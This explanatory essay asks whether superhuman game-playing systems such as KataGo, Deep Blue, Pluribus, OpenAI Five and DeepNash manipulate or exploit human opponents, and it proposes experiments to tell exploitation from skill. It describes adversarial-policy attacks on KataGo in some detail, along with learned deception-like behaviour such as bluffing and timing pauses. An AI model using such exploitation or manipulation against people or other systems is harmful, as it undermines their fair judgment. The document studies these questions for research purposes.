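The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tests notifications and page designs and keeps those that increase a target such as purchases. It could easily settle on designs we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is that manipulation never requires intention. Another is that it always does, so the algorithm manipulates no one. Some philosophers say instead that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or exert "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence that disregards whether it gives people reasons for what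 they do, a definition that software could easily meet. One could also trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care.

Requiring a fully formed plan for manipulation would be too strict even for people. Baron argues that someone can manipulate others if they want a result and are reckless about how they get it, and young children seem able to manipulate their parents without complicated intentions.

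Suppose a developer lets a chess program vary its reply times at random and keep whichever pattern wins the most games. The program might learn to pause after its opponent's mistakes, although it has no representation of the opponent's unease. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, but we can still ask whether the pauses exist because of their effect on people. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* similarly distinguishes incidental influence from a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome.

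Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A developer could apply this idea to a program that has learned a pattern of pauses by retraining it while showing opponents every reply after the same fixed interval, so that pausing had no effect on them. If the program no longer learned the pattern, it had probably learned it the first time because of how the pauses affected people.

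### The attacks on KataGo

The clearest case of exploitation without general skill is against a machine, the Go program KataGo. KataGo is very strong and, like AlphaZero, learned mainly by self-play. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training took about a million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

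The attacker plays badly from the start. It builds a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, the attacker surrounds the ring and captures it, though a person who had played Go for a few months might have saved it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

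The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 positions per move. Yet a Go novice on the team beat the attacker, and the attacker ended up with a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues look for this kind of circle as a sign of exploitation, because a program that was simply better at Go than KataGo would beat the amateurs too. The attack doesn't depend on superhuman calculation. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous handicap.

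KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost almost every game. After further training against the improved versions, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. They found an attack that did not use a ring and beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from making the capture it needed. The developers added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions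 per move.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The attacker from the final round still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate new attacker won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board from local patterns and might therefore misjudge a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly. A ring attack beat it in 78% of games. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that combining the two designs greatly reduced the original attacker's average success rate from about 70%, though Tseng and colleagues describe the combined design as still vulnerable.

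The team suspects that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself may rarely explore positions with rings and can settle on a way of judging groups that fails on them. In a discussion of the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added that several attacks that look new are still ring attacks.

These results mean that the word "superhuman" needs qualifying. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who led the work on defences, began to call such programs "typically superhuman", while Wu calls them superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. The results also show that a program can be very good at a game and still have a weakness that a much worse player can exploit. People probably have such weaknesses too, but finding them in the same way would be harder because it would be difficult to get volunteers to play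 a million games.

### Swapping the opponent

The opponent-swap test compares a system's results against people with its results against equally strong non-human opponents. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chess system scores 70% against people rated 2500 and 45% against engines rated 2500. We can turn the Elo formula around to convert each score into a rating difference:

rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score))

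The system performs like a player rated 2647 against the people, 147 points above them, and like one rated 2465 against the engines, 35 points below them. The gap is about 180 points. With 100 games against each group and no draws, the difference of 25 percentage points in win rate has a standard error of about 7, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 20 games against each, the standard error would be about 15 points, and the difference could easily be luck.

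The gap could still come from errors in the ratings. If the engines earned theirs by playing other engines, they might be worth 2682 in games against people. The system would then perform at 2647 against both groups, with no sign of exploitation. Errors of this size are realistic. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of a copy of AlphaZero on a scale for professional Go players and got figures from 3174 to 3813, depending on which weaker program they used as a reference point. Having the engines play the same people as the system would solve this problem. If the engines score 50% against those people, and the system still scores 70% against the people and 45% against the engines, the results form a circle like the one in the KataGo attacks.

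Even then, the explanation might not be psychological. An engine weakened by limited search or random mistakes may lose in different ways from a person of the same strength. A system that is especially good at long tactical sequences could do better against people just because they don't see far enough ahead. The test can also miss exploitation when people and weakened engines make the same errors. In Jansen's endgame experiments, the positions that were difficult for people were also difficult for a chess computer.

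Testing a system against several kinds of opponent would help show why it beats people. Maia imitates human moves but doesn't get tired or upset. A system that scored 70% against both people and an equally strong version of Maia would probably be taking advantage of the kinds of moves people play. If it scored 70% against people but only 45% against Maia, fatigue, time pressure or emotion would be a more likely explanation, although Maia might also have failed to copy some human mistakes.

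The choice of human opponents also matters, because people who challenge bots online are self-selected. Wang and colleagues note that these players may concentrate less than in a tournament, that some may cheat by using a program, and that they can play the same bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses. Lower concentration makes the bot look stronger, while cheating and repeated play make it look weaker. A better experiment would recruit players in advance, assign them at random to the system or a comparison engine, and limit how often they play.

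The KataGo attacker, an extreme case, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, and it lost to amateurs. However, it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, which may have contributed to its losses. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of people would have helped it much, but they did not test one.

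### Removing the opponent model or the human data

If a system beats people because it predicts their mistakes, removing those predictions should hurt its results against people more than against engines. The test needs both kinds of opponent because the change might make the system weaker against everyone.

Before they found the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained a simpler attacker that led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Against a version of KataGo that searched very little, this attacker won 88% of games when it modelled that search correctly and 15% when it assumed that KataGo did not search. The accurate model also used more computing power, but giving the less accurate attacker more search did not close the gap, so the quality of the predictions seems to explain most of the difference.

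Removing human games from the training data is a less precise test, because it could weaken a system like AlphaGo for reasons unrelated to exploitation. A system trained without them could also still become adapted to human opponents, for example if its developers tried several versions and released the one that beat the most people.

### Closing a channel

A program can affect human opponents through chat, the timing of its replies or a display of how confident it is. Researchers can test each channel by switching off the chat, making every reply take the same time, or hiding the display. If the program then does worse against people but no worse against engines, that channel had probably been helping it.

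Comparing Cicero's results with and without its messages would not show by itself whether it deceives people, because messages can carry honest offers as well as lies. Fixing a program's reply times also changes how long people can think during its turn, so a difference in results need not come from manipulation. A program that can't send messages or vary its reply times can still exploit people through its moves.

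Closing a channel can show what a system relies on now, but with more training it may come to rely on something else. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until doing so was safe, the simpler attacker lost all 1,600 test games, confirming that it had depended entirely on KataGo's early passes. But when they trained a new attacker against the protected version, it found the ring attack.

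### Giving people more time or a warning

More thinking time should help people who lose because they calculate too slowly, but it should help less if they misjudge the position in a way that further thought does not correct. People play better with more time against any opponent, so researchers would need to compare how much it helps against the superhuman system with how much it helps against an ordinary engine.

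Extra search only partly protected KataGo. The attacker's win rate fell from 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The researchers also chose five positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake and let it examine a billion possibilities in each, but it still chose a losing move every time.

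A system can improve with more time for several reasons. Wang and colleagues compare KataGo to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognise it. Similarly, a deeper search might lead KataGo to form fewer rings without judging them any better. The attacker can also adapt. When it trained against deeper searches, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring rose from 6.4 to 8.4.

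Warning players about a specific trick separates tricks from general skill more directly, because the warning might help them, whereas being told that their opponent calculates better won't help them much. Tseng and colleagues say that the defence against the ring attack is easy to explain to novices. For a chess program, researchers could tell some players which traps it favours and give others general advice of the same length. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses a related design for conversations, in which an interface discloses manipulative tactics to the user and the researchers measure how far the user's beliefs shift.

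If the warning has no effect, exploitation is still possible. People may know about a bias and still be unable to avoid it, or watch so carefully for one trap that they miss another.

### Looking for objectively worse moves

A system that chooses a weaker move because people handle it badly is taking a risk to exploit them. The program that attacks KataGo does the same to KataGo from the opening, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is above 90% before the tenth move. KataGo's estimates are badly wrong later in the same games, so it matters who or what judges the moves. Wang and colleagues relied on an expert human player to identify the real mistakes. In a chess endgame, a complete database can show for certain which moves are mistakes.

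A bad move alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because weak programs also play bad moves by mistake. Stronger evidence would be a system that plays a move its own evaluation ranks below another, and does so only when it expects a human opponent. The absence of such moves proves little, because a system can also exploit people through its choice among equally good moves.

### Inspecting the training and the network

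The stated objective of a game-playing system is often just to win. AlphaZero and the KataGo attacker shared this objective, but AlphaZero trained against itself, while the attacker trained against one particular victim. Carroll and colleagues stress the need to examine the whole training setup. They suggest drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether any path leads from the system's actions to its reward through a person's beliefs or behaviour. A poker program that learns only by self-play has no such path during training, but a program rewarded for beating live opponents does, though it may never learn to use it.

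Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activity in two positions that were identical except for one stone, which completed a ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer but differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same places, which suggests that they are connected to the weakness.

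In a system that plays people, researchers could look for a signal that tracks how likely the opponent is to make a mistake. They would then have to alter the signal and see whether the system's moves changed, because a network that predicts human moves might contain such a signal without using it to choose its own. Some systems may not contain one at all. The program that learned when to pause had a habit that won games but no representation of unease. Researchers would find a habit like that more easily by changing the program's opponents than by searching its network.

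## What the match records of superhuman systems show

The people who organised the best-known matches between humans and machines wanted to know who would win. They had no control groups, so the evidence consists of scores, game records, a few program logs and what the players said afterwards. To interpret it, we also need to know what each system had learned about people before the match.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

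Deep Blue beat Kasparov in New York in May 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov had won their first match the year before. Six games are too few to show who was stronger, and the margin was only one point, so anything that upset Kasparov could have decided the match.

Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second and assumed that its opponent would find the best reply. It did not model human error. Its human knowledge came from its opening book and from grandmasters who helped tune it. One of them, Joel Benjamin, worked on it full-time from August 1996, according to the University of Alberta's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. In a 2007 magazine column, *Wolff Morrow*, Benjamin recalled making the machine play blocked positions repeatedly and tuning it to open them with pawn moves.

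IBM's programmers could study a lifetime of Kasparov's games, as Broekhuyse (2017) points out in *Garry Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Kasparov asked to see Deep Blue's games too, but the contract covered only games from official competitions, and there weren't any.

Kasparov won game 1, but near the end the machine made a strange rook move that lost at once. Feng-hsiung Hsu, its main developer, later wrote that a bug had caused the move and that a colleague fixed the bug that night. Finley, a technology journalist, reports that another designer, Murray Campbell, told the statistician Nate Silver that the machine had failed to select a move and picked one at random. Silver argued that Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence.

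Silver's claim that a programming error unintentionally unsettled the world champion rests on weak evidence. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum discussion that quotes Hsu's book, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt calls the idea speculation. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, an interview with the chess journalist Peter Doggers 27 years later, Kasparov said that game 2 was what haunted him.

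In that game Kasparov expected Deep Blue to advance its queen and win pawns. It instead played a quiet bishop move that denied him counterplay, and he suspected that a human had intervened. Deep Blue's log suggests that the move came from the program's ordinary search. The program ranked the queen move highest until the eleventh level of the search, where its score fell from 0.55 of a pawn to 0.32 and the bishop move scored 0.37. Hyatt's program, Crafty, made the same switch within half a minute on later hardware.

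Kasparov then resigned in a position that may have been a draw. The machine's last move had allowed perpetual check, an endless series of checks that its king could not escape. Kasparov told Doggers that he would have played on against a person, but assumed that a machine could not have missed the draw. His belief about his opponent probably did change his decision. If he had drawn this game and the others had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3. But Deep Blue, which had played well until that mistake, had no means of deliberately creating this belief.

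The next three games were draws. In *Machines That Play (Post Deep Blue)*, samin reports that The New York Times found Kasparov's play in game 3 uncharacteristically cautious. That could be a sign of damaged confidence, but he had also planned to play cautiously. He had prepared quiet openings outside his usual style because he expected a computer to handle them badly.

Game 6 lasted only 19 moves. On his seventh, Kasparov pushed a pawn and allowed a well-known knight sacrifice that wrecked his position. The Independent's chess column saw signs that he had lost his composure, but also thought he had simply forgotten to play another move first. Kasparov told Doggers that "psychologically I was already crushed" and that he had needed a rest day after game 5, but also that he had believed the machine would never make the sacrifice. We cannot tell from the moves alone which of his explanations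 is right.

If Kasparov was counting on Deep Blue to decline the sacrifice, he was the one playing exploitatively, choosing a move that was bad against a perfect opponent because he expected this one to reply wrongly. His team had a poor model of Deep Blue. They were convinced that it took its openings from a commercial program called ChessGenius, and they had Malcolm Pein, an International Master, buy them a copy even though he told them they were wrong. Deep Blue's team had in fact put the sacrifice in the machine's opening book.

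The most direct claim of psychological tactics comes from a 2009 interview in the magazine New in Chess with Miguel Illescas, another grandmaster who worked for IBM. According to Broekhuyse, Illescas said the team had programmed Deep Blue to take much longer than its standard three minutes over some moves, to make Kasparov wonder what it was doing. He said that "the machine becomes unpredictable, which was our main goal." He also said IBM had replaced Kasparov's security guard with one who spoke Russian and could report what Kasparov told his assistants.

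Kasparov replied in a letter in the magazine that the interview strengthened his doubts about IBM. The Chess Connoisseur's *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (2009) summarises the letter, which concentrated on how the team had anticipated his openings. Illescas had said that the team entered the knight sacrifice on the morning of game 6. Hsu and Benjamin both wrote that it had been in the opening book for weeks, and when Doggers asked Illescas about this, he accepted that Benjamin knew better. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim about reply times, which seems to rest on the same interview, but it doesn't refute that claim.

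Kasparov told Doggers that he thought the bishop move in game 2 had taken 14 minutes. The log entry for that move ends at 199, presumably in seconds, which is just over three minutes. Kasparov may have misremembered, or the machine may have waited after it finished searching. Comparing the logs with a record of the playing clock for every move would be a good test of Illescas's claim. Even if the waits were deliberate, the team chose them, so they would not be evidence that the machine had learned anything about people.

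### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. It had learned first from human games, so it could predict what a strong player would do. Its search used these predictions to choose which moves to examine for both sides, then looked for the best of them. It did not rely on Lee making a typical mistake.

In game 2, AlphaGo placed a stone in an area that professionals would normally have avoided. Its developers later said that the network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. The move astonished the commentators, and Lee left the room for a while before he answered it. But AlphaGo chose the move because its search rated it highly, and that rating did not depend on whether the move would surprise anyone. In game 4, Lee played a surprising move himself, after which AlphaGo made several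 poor moves and lost.

After the match, Lee said that people could not equal the program's concentration or its freedom from nerves. Both are advantages in a long match, but they are different from making an opponent nervous, and a program would have them even if it had no information about people.

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by self-play, without the human games used to train the version that had played Lee. It beat that version by 100 games to none. Superhuman strength therefore did not require human data. Both players were machines, so the match cannot show whether human data had given the earlier version an extra advantage against people. AlphaZero's published matches have the same limitation. Its results against Stockfish, another program, are good evidence of strength but not of any effect on human opponents.

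### Libratus and Pluribus

Strong play is harder to separate from psychology in poker because good players have to bluff. Libratus and its successor Pluribus learned to bluff by self-play, using counterfactual regret minimisation. Each program plays simulated hands against itself and works out how much better it would have done with each action it did not take. It keeps a running total of these differences, called regrets, and chooses actions with large positive totals more often.

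In the earlier example, a player bet the size of the pot with either the best hand or nothing. The bluff makes money if the opponent folds more than half the time. When the program's copy folds too often, the program's regret for not bluffing grows, so it bluffs more. Once bluffs make up more than a third of its bets, calling becomes profitable, so the copy calls more and bluffing starts to lose money. Averaged over many hands, the strategy settles near one bluff for every two strong bets, and the copy calls about half the time. This process requires no information about what a person might think or feel. *How Human Brains Outwit Supercomputers* (Moseman, 2012) reports that earlier poker programs from the University of Alberta bluffed on the same principle.

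Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days in January 2017. Its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) that it won an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, was $100, so Libratus won about $14.70 a hand, or roughly $1.76 million in chips altogether. If the hands were independent and the two sides equally strong, a win this large would occur about once in 5,000 such matches.

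The program did change during the match. Each night it identified bet sizes the professionals had used that its plan did not cover well, and computed near-equilibrium replies to the most important ones. Jimmy Chou, one of the four professionals, said that whenever they found a weakness, it was gone the next day. Another, Dong Kim, said that it felt like playing someone who could see his cards. The program was using their bets to find holes in its own strategy and made no attempt to profit from any player's habits, though to the players it could look like an opponent who was studying them.

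Pluribus extended this approach to six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing on average, so the evidence for its strength comes from its games. Brown and Sandholm describe two experiments in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). In the first, Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1 to 97, even after a statistical correction that removed much of the luck. In the second, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, and the copies won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. These results favour Pluribus, but much less decisively than the two-player match favoured Libratus.

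Pluribus did not adapt to individual opponents either. When it searched, it allowed for each remaining player switching to a strategy that folded, called or raised more often than Pluribus's own basic strategy, so it did not rely on a single prediction of how they would play.

### OpenAI Five and its announced odds

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It learned by playing against itself. In August 2018 it won two of three games against a team of strong players, most of them former professionals. It lost two games to stronger players later that month, but in April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

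During these matches, OpenAI Five posted its estimated chance of winning in a chat that both teams could read. *The OpenAI Five* describes a message in the first game against OG that put this chance above 95%. The crowd laughed, and the commentators said the game looked even. The Game Haus (2019) called the messages trash talk.

The system probably did not learn to send these chat messages. OpenAI (2018) explains that its engineers added a win-probability output in June 2018 so that they could see what the network was predicting. Before the first August game began, this output stood at 95%, although human observers thought the teams were evenly matched. OpenAI's account does not mention the chat, but The Game Haus says a message appeared whenever the estimate crossed a threshold. That sounds like a display somebody attached to the network, and nothing suggests that training rewarded the messages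 for their effect on opponents.

The system also announced its odds when they were bad. In the third game in August 2018, the audience deliberately chose a poor set of characters for it. The system put its chance of winning at 2.9% before the start, and GosuGamers reports that it kept telling its opponents that the odds were against it. A player trying to intimidate the other team would have kept quiet. The messages against OG may still have worried the players, but we would have to turn them off in some games to find out whether they affected the result.

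OpenAI Five's opponents talked more about its speed. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the player Fogged says that human teams pause to work out whether they are stronger before they attack, while the system attacked instantly. Another player, Merlini, was surprised by how early it chased opponents into dangerous areas and said this took a while to get used to. Unfamiliarity probably hurt the human team, but so did the system's timing, which their teammate MoonMeander thought no person could match.

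If unfamiliarity was a large part of the problem, practice should have helped. After the defeat, OG's Johan Sundstein (N0tail) said his team would certainly win at least one of five more games and do better still over ten (Irpan, 2019). OpenAI never gave OG a long rematch, but it opened the system to the public for a few days, and the system won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. A few teams learned to exploit it and beat it repeatedly, but most did not manage to in the time they had.

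### Stratego and other games of hidden information

In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and try to capture the other's flag. Each player can see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are, until two pieces meet and the weaker one leaves the board. This leaves a lot of room for bluffing, and developers have tried systems both with and without stored knowledge of human habits.

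Imer Satz's program Probe relied heavily on knowledge of how people play. Satz told Moseman that the program took into account that people often attack with weak pieces to mislead an opponent and tend to put their strongest pieces on the right. It also stored records of how individual opponents had arranged their pieces in earlier games, information that Satz called "devastatingly strong". Some people had played it thousands of times. Probe had won several computer championships, but in 2012 it was only about as good as an average human player.

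DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego system, used no human games and did not explicitly estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained it by self-play to approach an equilibrium strategy (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). It won all 30 games against Probe. This result shows that knowledge of human habits did not make up for Probe's weaker play, but not that such knowledge is useless, because the two programs differed in many other ways, including ten years of progress in machine learning.

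DeepNash learned to bluff, which Satz thought was very hard to program because a bluff is a lie. In one game it used a scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a much stronger one, as if the scout were its most powerful piece. The human opponent tried to catch the scout with a spy, which can defeat the most powerful piece, and lost the spy. Perolat and colleagues use words such as "deception" for convenience. The move did lead a person to a false belief, but DeepNash had learned it by playing against copies of itself.

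DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online platform. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the opponents did not know they were facing a machine, so intimidation by a famous program cannot explain the wins. But the opponents also had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses, and most of the strongest players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, where opponents knew they were playing DeepNash, it won 19 games and lost nine, including losses to most of the top players it faced.

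Sokota and colleagues later built Ataraxos, the first system to reach a superhuman level at Stratego. It too learned only by self-play, but it also searches before each move. A separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out possible continuations from those predictions. The network learned from Ataraxos's own games, so it models an opponent who plays like Ataraxos. The researchers randomly disabled parts of the network during training so that it would work better against opponents who play differently, such as people.

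In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15, lost one and drew four. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, its chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 3,900. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and was paid extra for every win or draw. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

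In a faster version of the game with eight pieces a side, Niemeijer lost to the program without search by 26 games to 21, with three draws. He then lost to the program with search by 31 to 14, with five draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent. That experience was not enough to offset the gain from search. We would expect this result if the program won by playing better, but also if it used a trick that Niemeijer could not learn to resist.

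Players' comments about Ataraxos sound much more like descriptions of psychological exploitation. They found its pieces hard to read and its delaying tactics rude, and called some of its gambles "arrogant". They said it seemed "preternaturally lucky" and that its opponents always seemed to do what it wanted. Self-play can produce all of these impressions. A program that conceals its own pieces well and guesses its opponent's accurately will win many gambles that look reckless to someone who can't see the probabilities. The opponent feels manipulated, although the program never observed a human reaction in training.

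A match against an equally strong non-human opponent would have made these results more informative. Ataraxos won 97 to 99 percent of its games against five older programs, but they were far too weak to serve as a comparison. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match against DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online war game in which players see only part of the map, rewarding it only for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. These samples are large for matches against people, and they establish the program's strength far better than six games established Deep Blue's. But like the older records, they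 do not show whether the program won by exploiting human psychology or simply by playing better.

### Did the pressure cause the losses?

Some of the effects that unsettled players came from a system's training, while others came from its makers or from accidents. Only the effects of training are evidence about what game-playing systems learn to do to people. The table suggests a way to test each effect.

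| What players faced | Where it came from | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's strange rook move | A bug | Show players such a move and see whether they then overrate the machine |
| Deep Blue's long waits | Its team, if Illescas is right | Make every reply take the same time |
| OpenAI Five's announced odds | Engineers, most likely | Turn off the messages in half the games |
| OpenAI Five's instant attacks | Self-play | Slow its reactions, and do the same against other programs |
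| Ataraxos's bluffs and gambles | Self-play | Compare it with an equally strong program that gambles less |

The players' accounts are better evidence of what they felt than of why they lost. Most of them spoke after a defeat, when pressure and surprise are natural explanations, and we don't know how they would have played if they had been calmer. Researchers could use a strong engine to check whether a player made more mistakes against the machine than against people, but they would have to compare positions of similar difficulty, because a stronger opponent creates harder ones.

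A simpler experiment would vary what players believe by having one program play people of similar strength and telling only half of them that it is a machine. If the informed players did worse, the belief itself was making them lose more games. If they did better, it was probably helping them look for the machine's weaknesses. DeepNash's games on Gravon and at the world championship come close to this experiment, but the informed players were also much stronger, so we can't tell how much of their better score came from knowing they faced a machine.

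## Chess engines trained to profit from human mistakes

DeepNash and Ataraxos learned by playing copies of themselves, so their training did not target human habits. Volunteers built the Leela odds bots, by contrast, to win games that the bots start a piece or more behind, which no engine can do unless its opponent makes mistakes. The developers first made the engine account for mistakes in general, and later trained it on the kinds that people make.

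*One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by Larry Kaufman, reports that the bots passed a million games on Lichess on 6 December 2025, almost 700,000 of them at queen odds. Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the bots on home computers, writes their opening book and tunes their settings. For about the first year, the bots relied on contempt, a setting that treats the opponent as weaker than the engine. The developers then trained networks for particular handicaps, and in February 2025 they added a new search method called search-contempt.

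### Contempt

Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. A setting called contempt adjusts these estimates as if the engine were stronger than its opponent by a chosen number of Elo points. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists 450 among the early settings, a gap at which the weaker player would score about 7% from an equal position.

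The adjustment makes the engine favor complicated positions over simplified ones, because a stronger player gains more when the opponent still has many chances to make mistakes. But it doesn't account for which mistakes people make, and it would be the same for any weaker opponent, human or not.

Contempt also worked less well as the handicap grew. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the quality of play fell quickly when several pieces were missing. With the bishops gone, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weaknesses in its pawns. It had learned from normal chess, where such positions rarely occur.

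### Networks that predict human moves

To train the engine for odds games, the developers needed opponents that make human mistakes and can play hundreds of thousands of games. Human-like networks such as Maia serve as these opponents.

These networks have improved since the first Maia. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on 884,049 positions from online blitz games. They left out the first ten moves, which players often know by heart, and everything after a player's clock first dropped below 30 seconds. The original Maia networks predicted 51.6% of the human moves and Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. Allie, a rival network that also searches, reached 55.9%, and Maia-3 reached 57.1%.

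No model can predict every human move, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. Buffett (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, tested three recent models on blitz games from September 2026, and each predicted between 57.3% and 57.5% of the moves. Maia-3 predicted about 63% of the moves of players rated above 2600, but only 48% for those rated between 600 and 1000. A version of Stockfish limited to the player's rating chose the same move as the player only 24 to 40% of the time.

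A model that predicts human moves well can still play at the wrong strength. Buffett notes that if a model usually picks sensible moves but makes a bizarre blunder 5% of the time, it will average two such blunders in a 40-move game. Buffett also found that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that Allie was evenly matched with people rated from 1100 to 2500, but those people knew they were playing a bot.

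In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) combined Maia-3 with evaluations from Stockfish's search. For players rated above 3000 in Lichess blitz, this raised the share of correct predictions from 60.1% to 66.1%. It made almost no difference for players between 2500 and 2800, though Carlson had search results for only a few of their games. The improvement was largest where Maia-3's top prediction lost to a tactic and the human avoided it, so a network that predicts from patterns alone overestimates how often elite players miss tactics.

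### Training with a piece missing

In each training game, an ordinary Leela network or an odds network plays White with a piece missing against a human-like network playing Black. The first opponents were versions of Maia that imitate players rated about 1900 and 2200, along with two stronger networks called Elite 1 and Elite 2. The developers later trained their own opponent networks.

Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explains in Kaufman's thread that the two sides never swap colours because the network learns something different from each. It learns how to play a piece down from White's moves and how people tend to reply, including the replies that lose, from Black's. When the finished bot has to play Black, the program swaps the colours before passing the position to the network.

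Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 training games, far fewer than AlphaZero's 44 million, because the developers started from a strong chess network. Kaufman thinks starting from scratch would take millions of games but might produce a stronger bot.

The choice of training opponents limits what the bots can have learned about people. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* believes that Maia gets no information about the time control. Some of the human mistakes Maia copies will have come from tired or hurried players, but Maia never tires, so a bot that trains against it gets no reward for tiring or hurrying its opponent. If a person loses because of nerves, the bot benefits, but it never trained to make people nervous.

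### Freezing the opponent's replies

A search like AlphaZero's runs many simulated visits to possible moves. At each position s, it sends the next visit to the move a with the largest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier visits to that move, from the point of view of the side to move, and

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the probability that the network assigns to the move, N(s, a) is the number of visits the move has received, N(s) is the total number of visits for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. At first the search mostly follows the network's predictions. As visits accumulate, U shrinks and the choice of moves depends more on the search results. The search chooses moves this way for both players, so the longer it runs, the stronger the play it predicts from the opponent.

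Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changes the rule for the opponent's turns only. The method sets a limit, L, on the number of visits during which the opponent's play can improve:

On the engine's turns, and on the opponent's turns while N(s) ≤ L:
the next visit goes to the move with the largest Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

On the opponent's turns once N(s) > L:
probability of visiting a = N_L(s, a) / L

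N_L(s, a) is the number of visits the move had received when the total reached L. From that point the opponent's choices stay in the same proportions, however badly some of them turn out. If L is infinite, the rule is the same as ordinary search.

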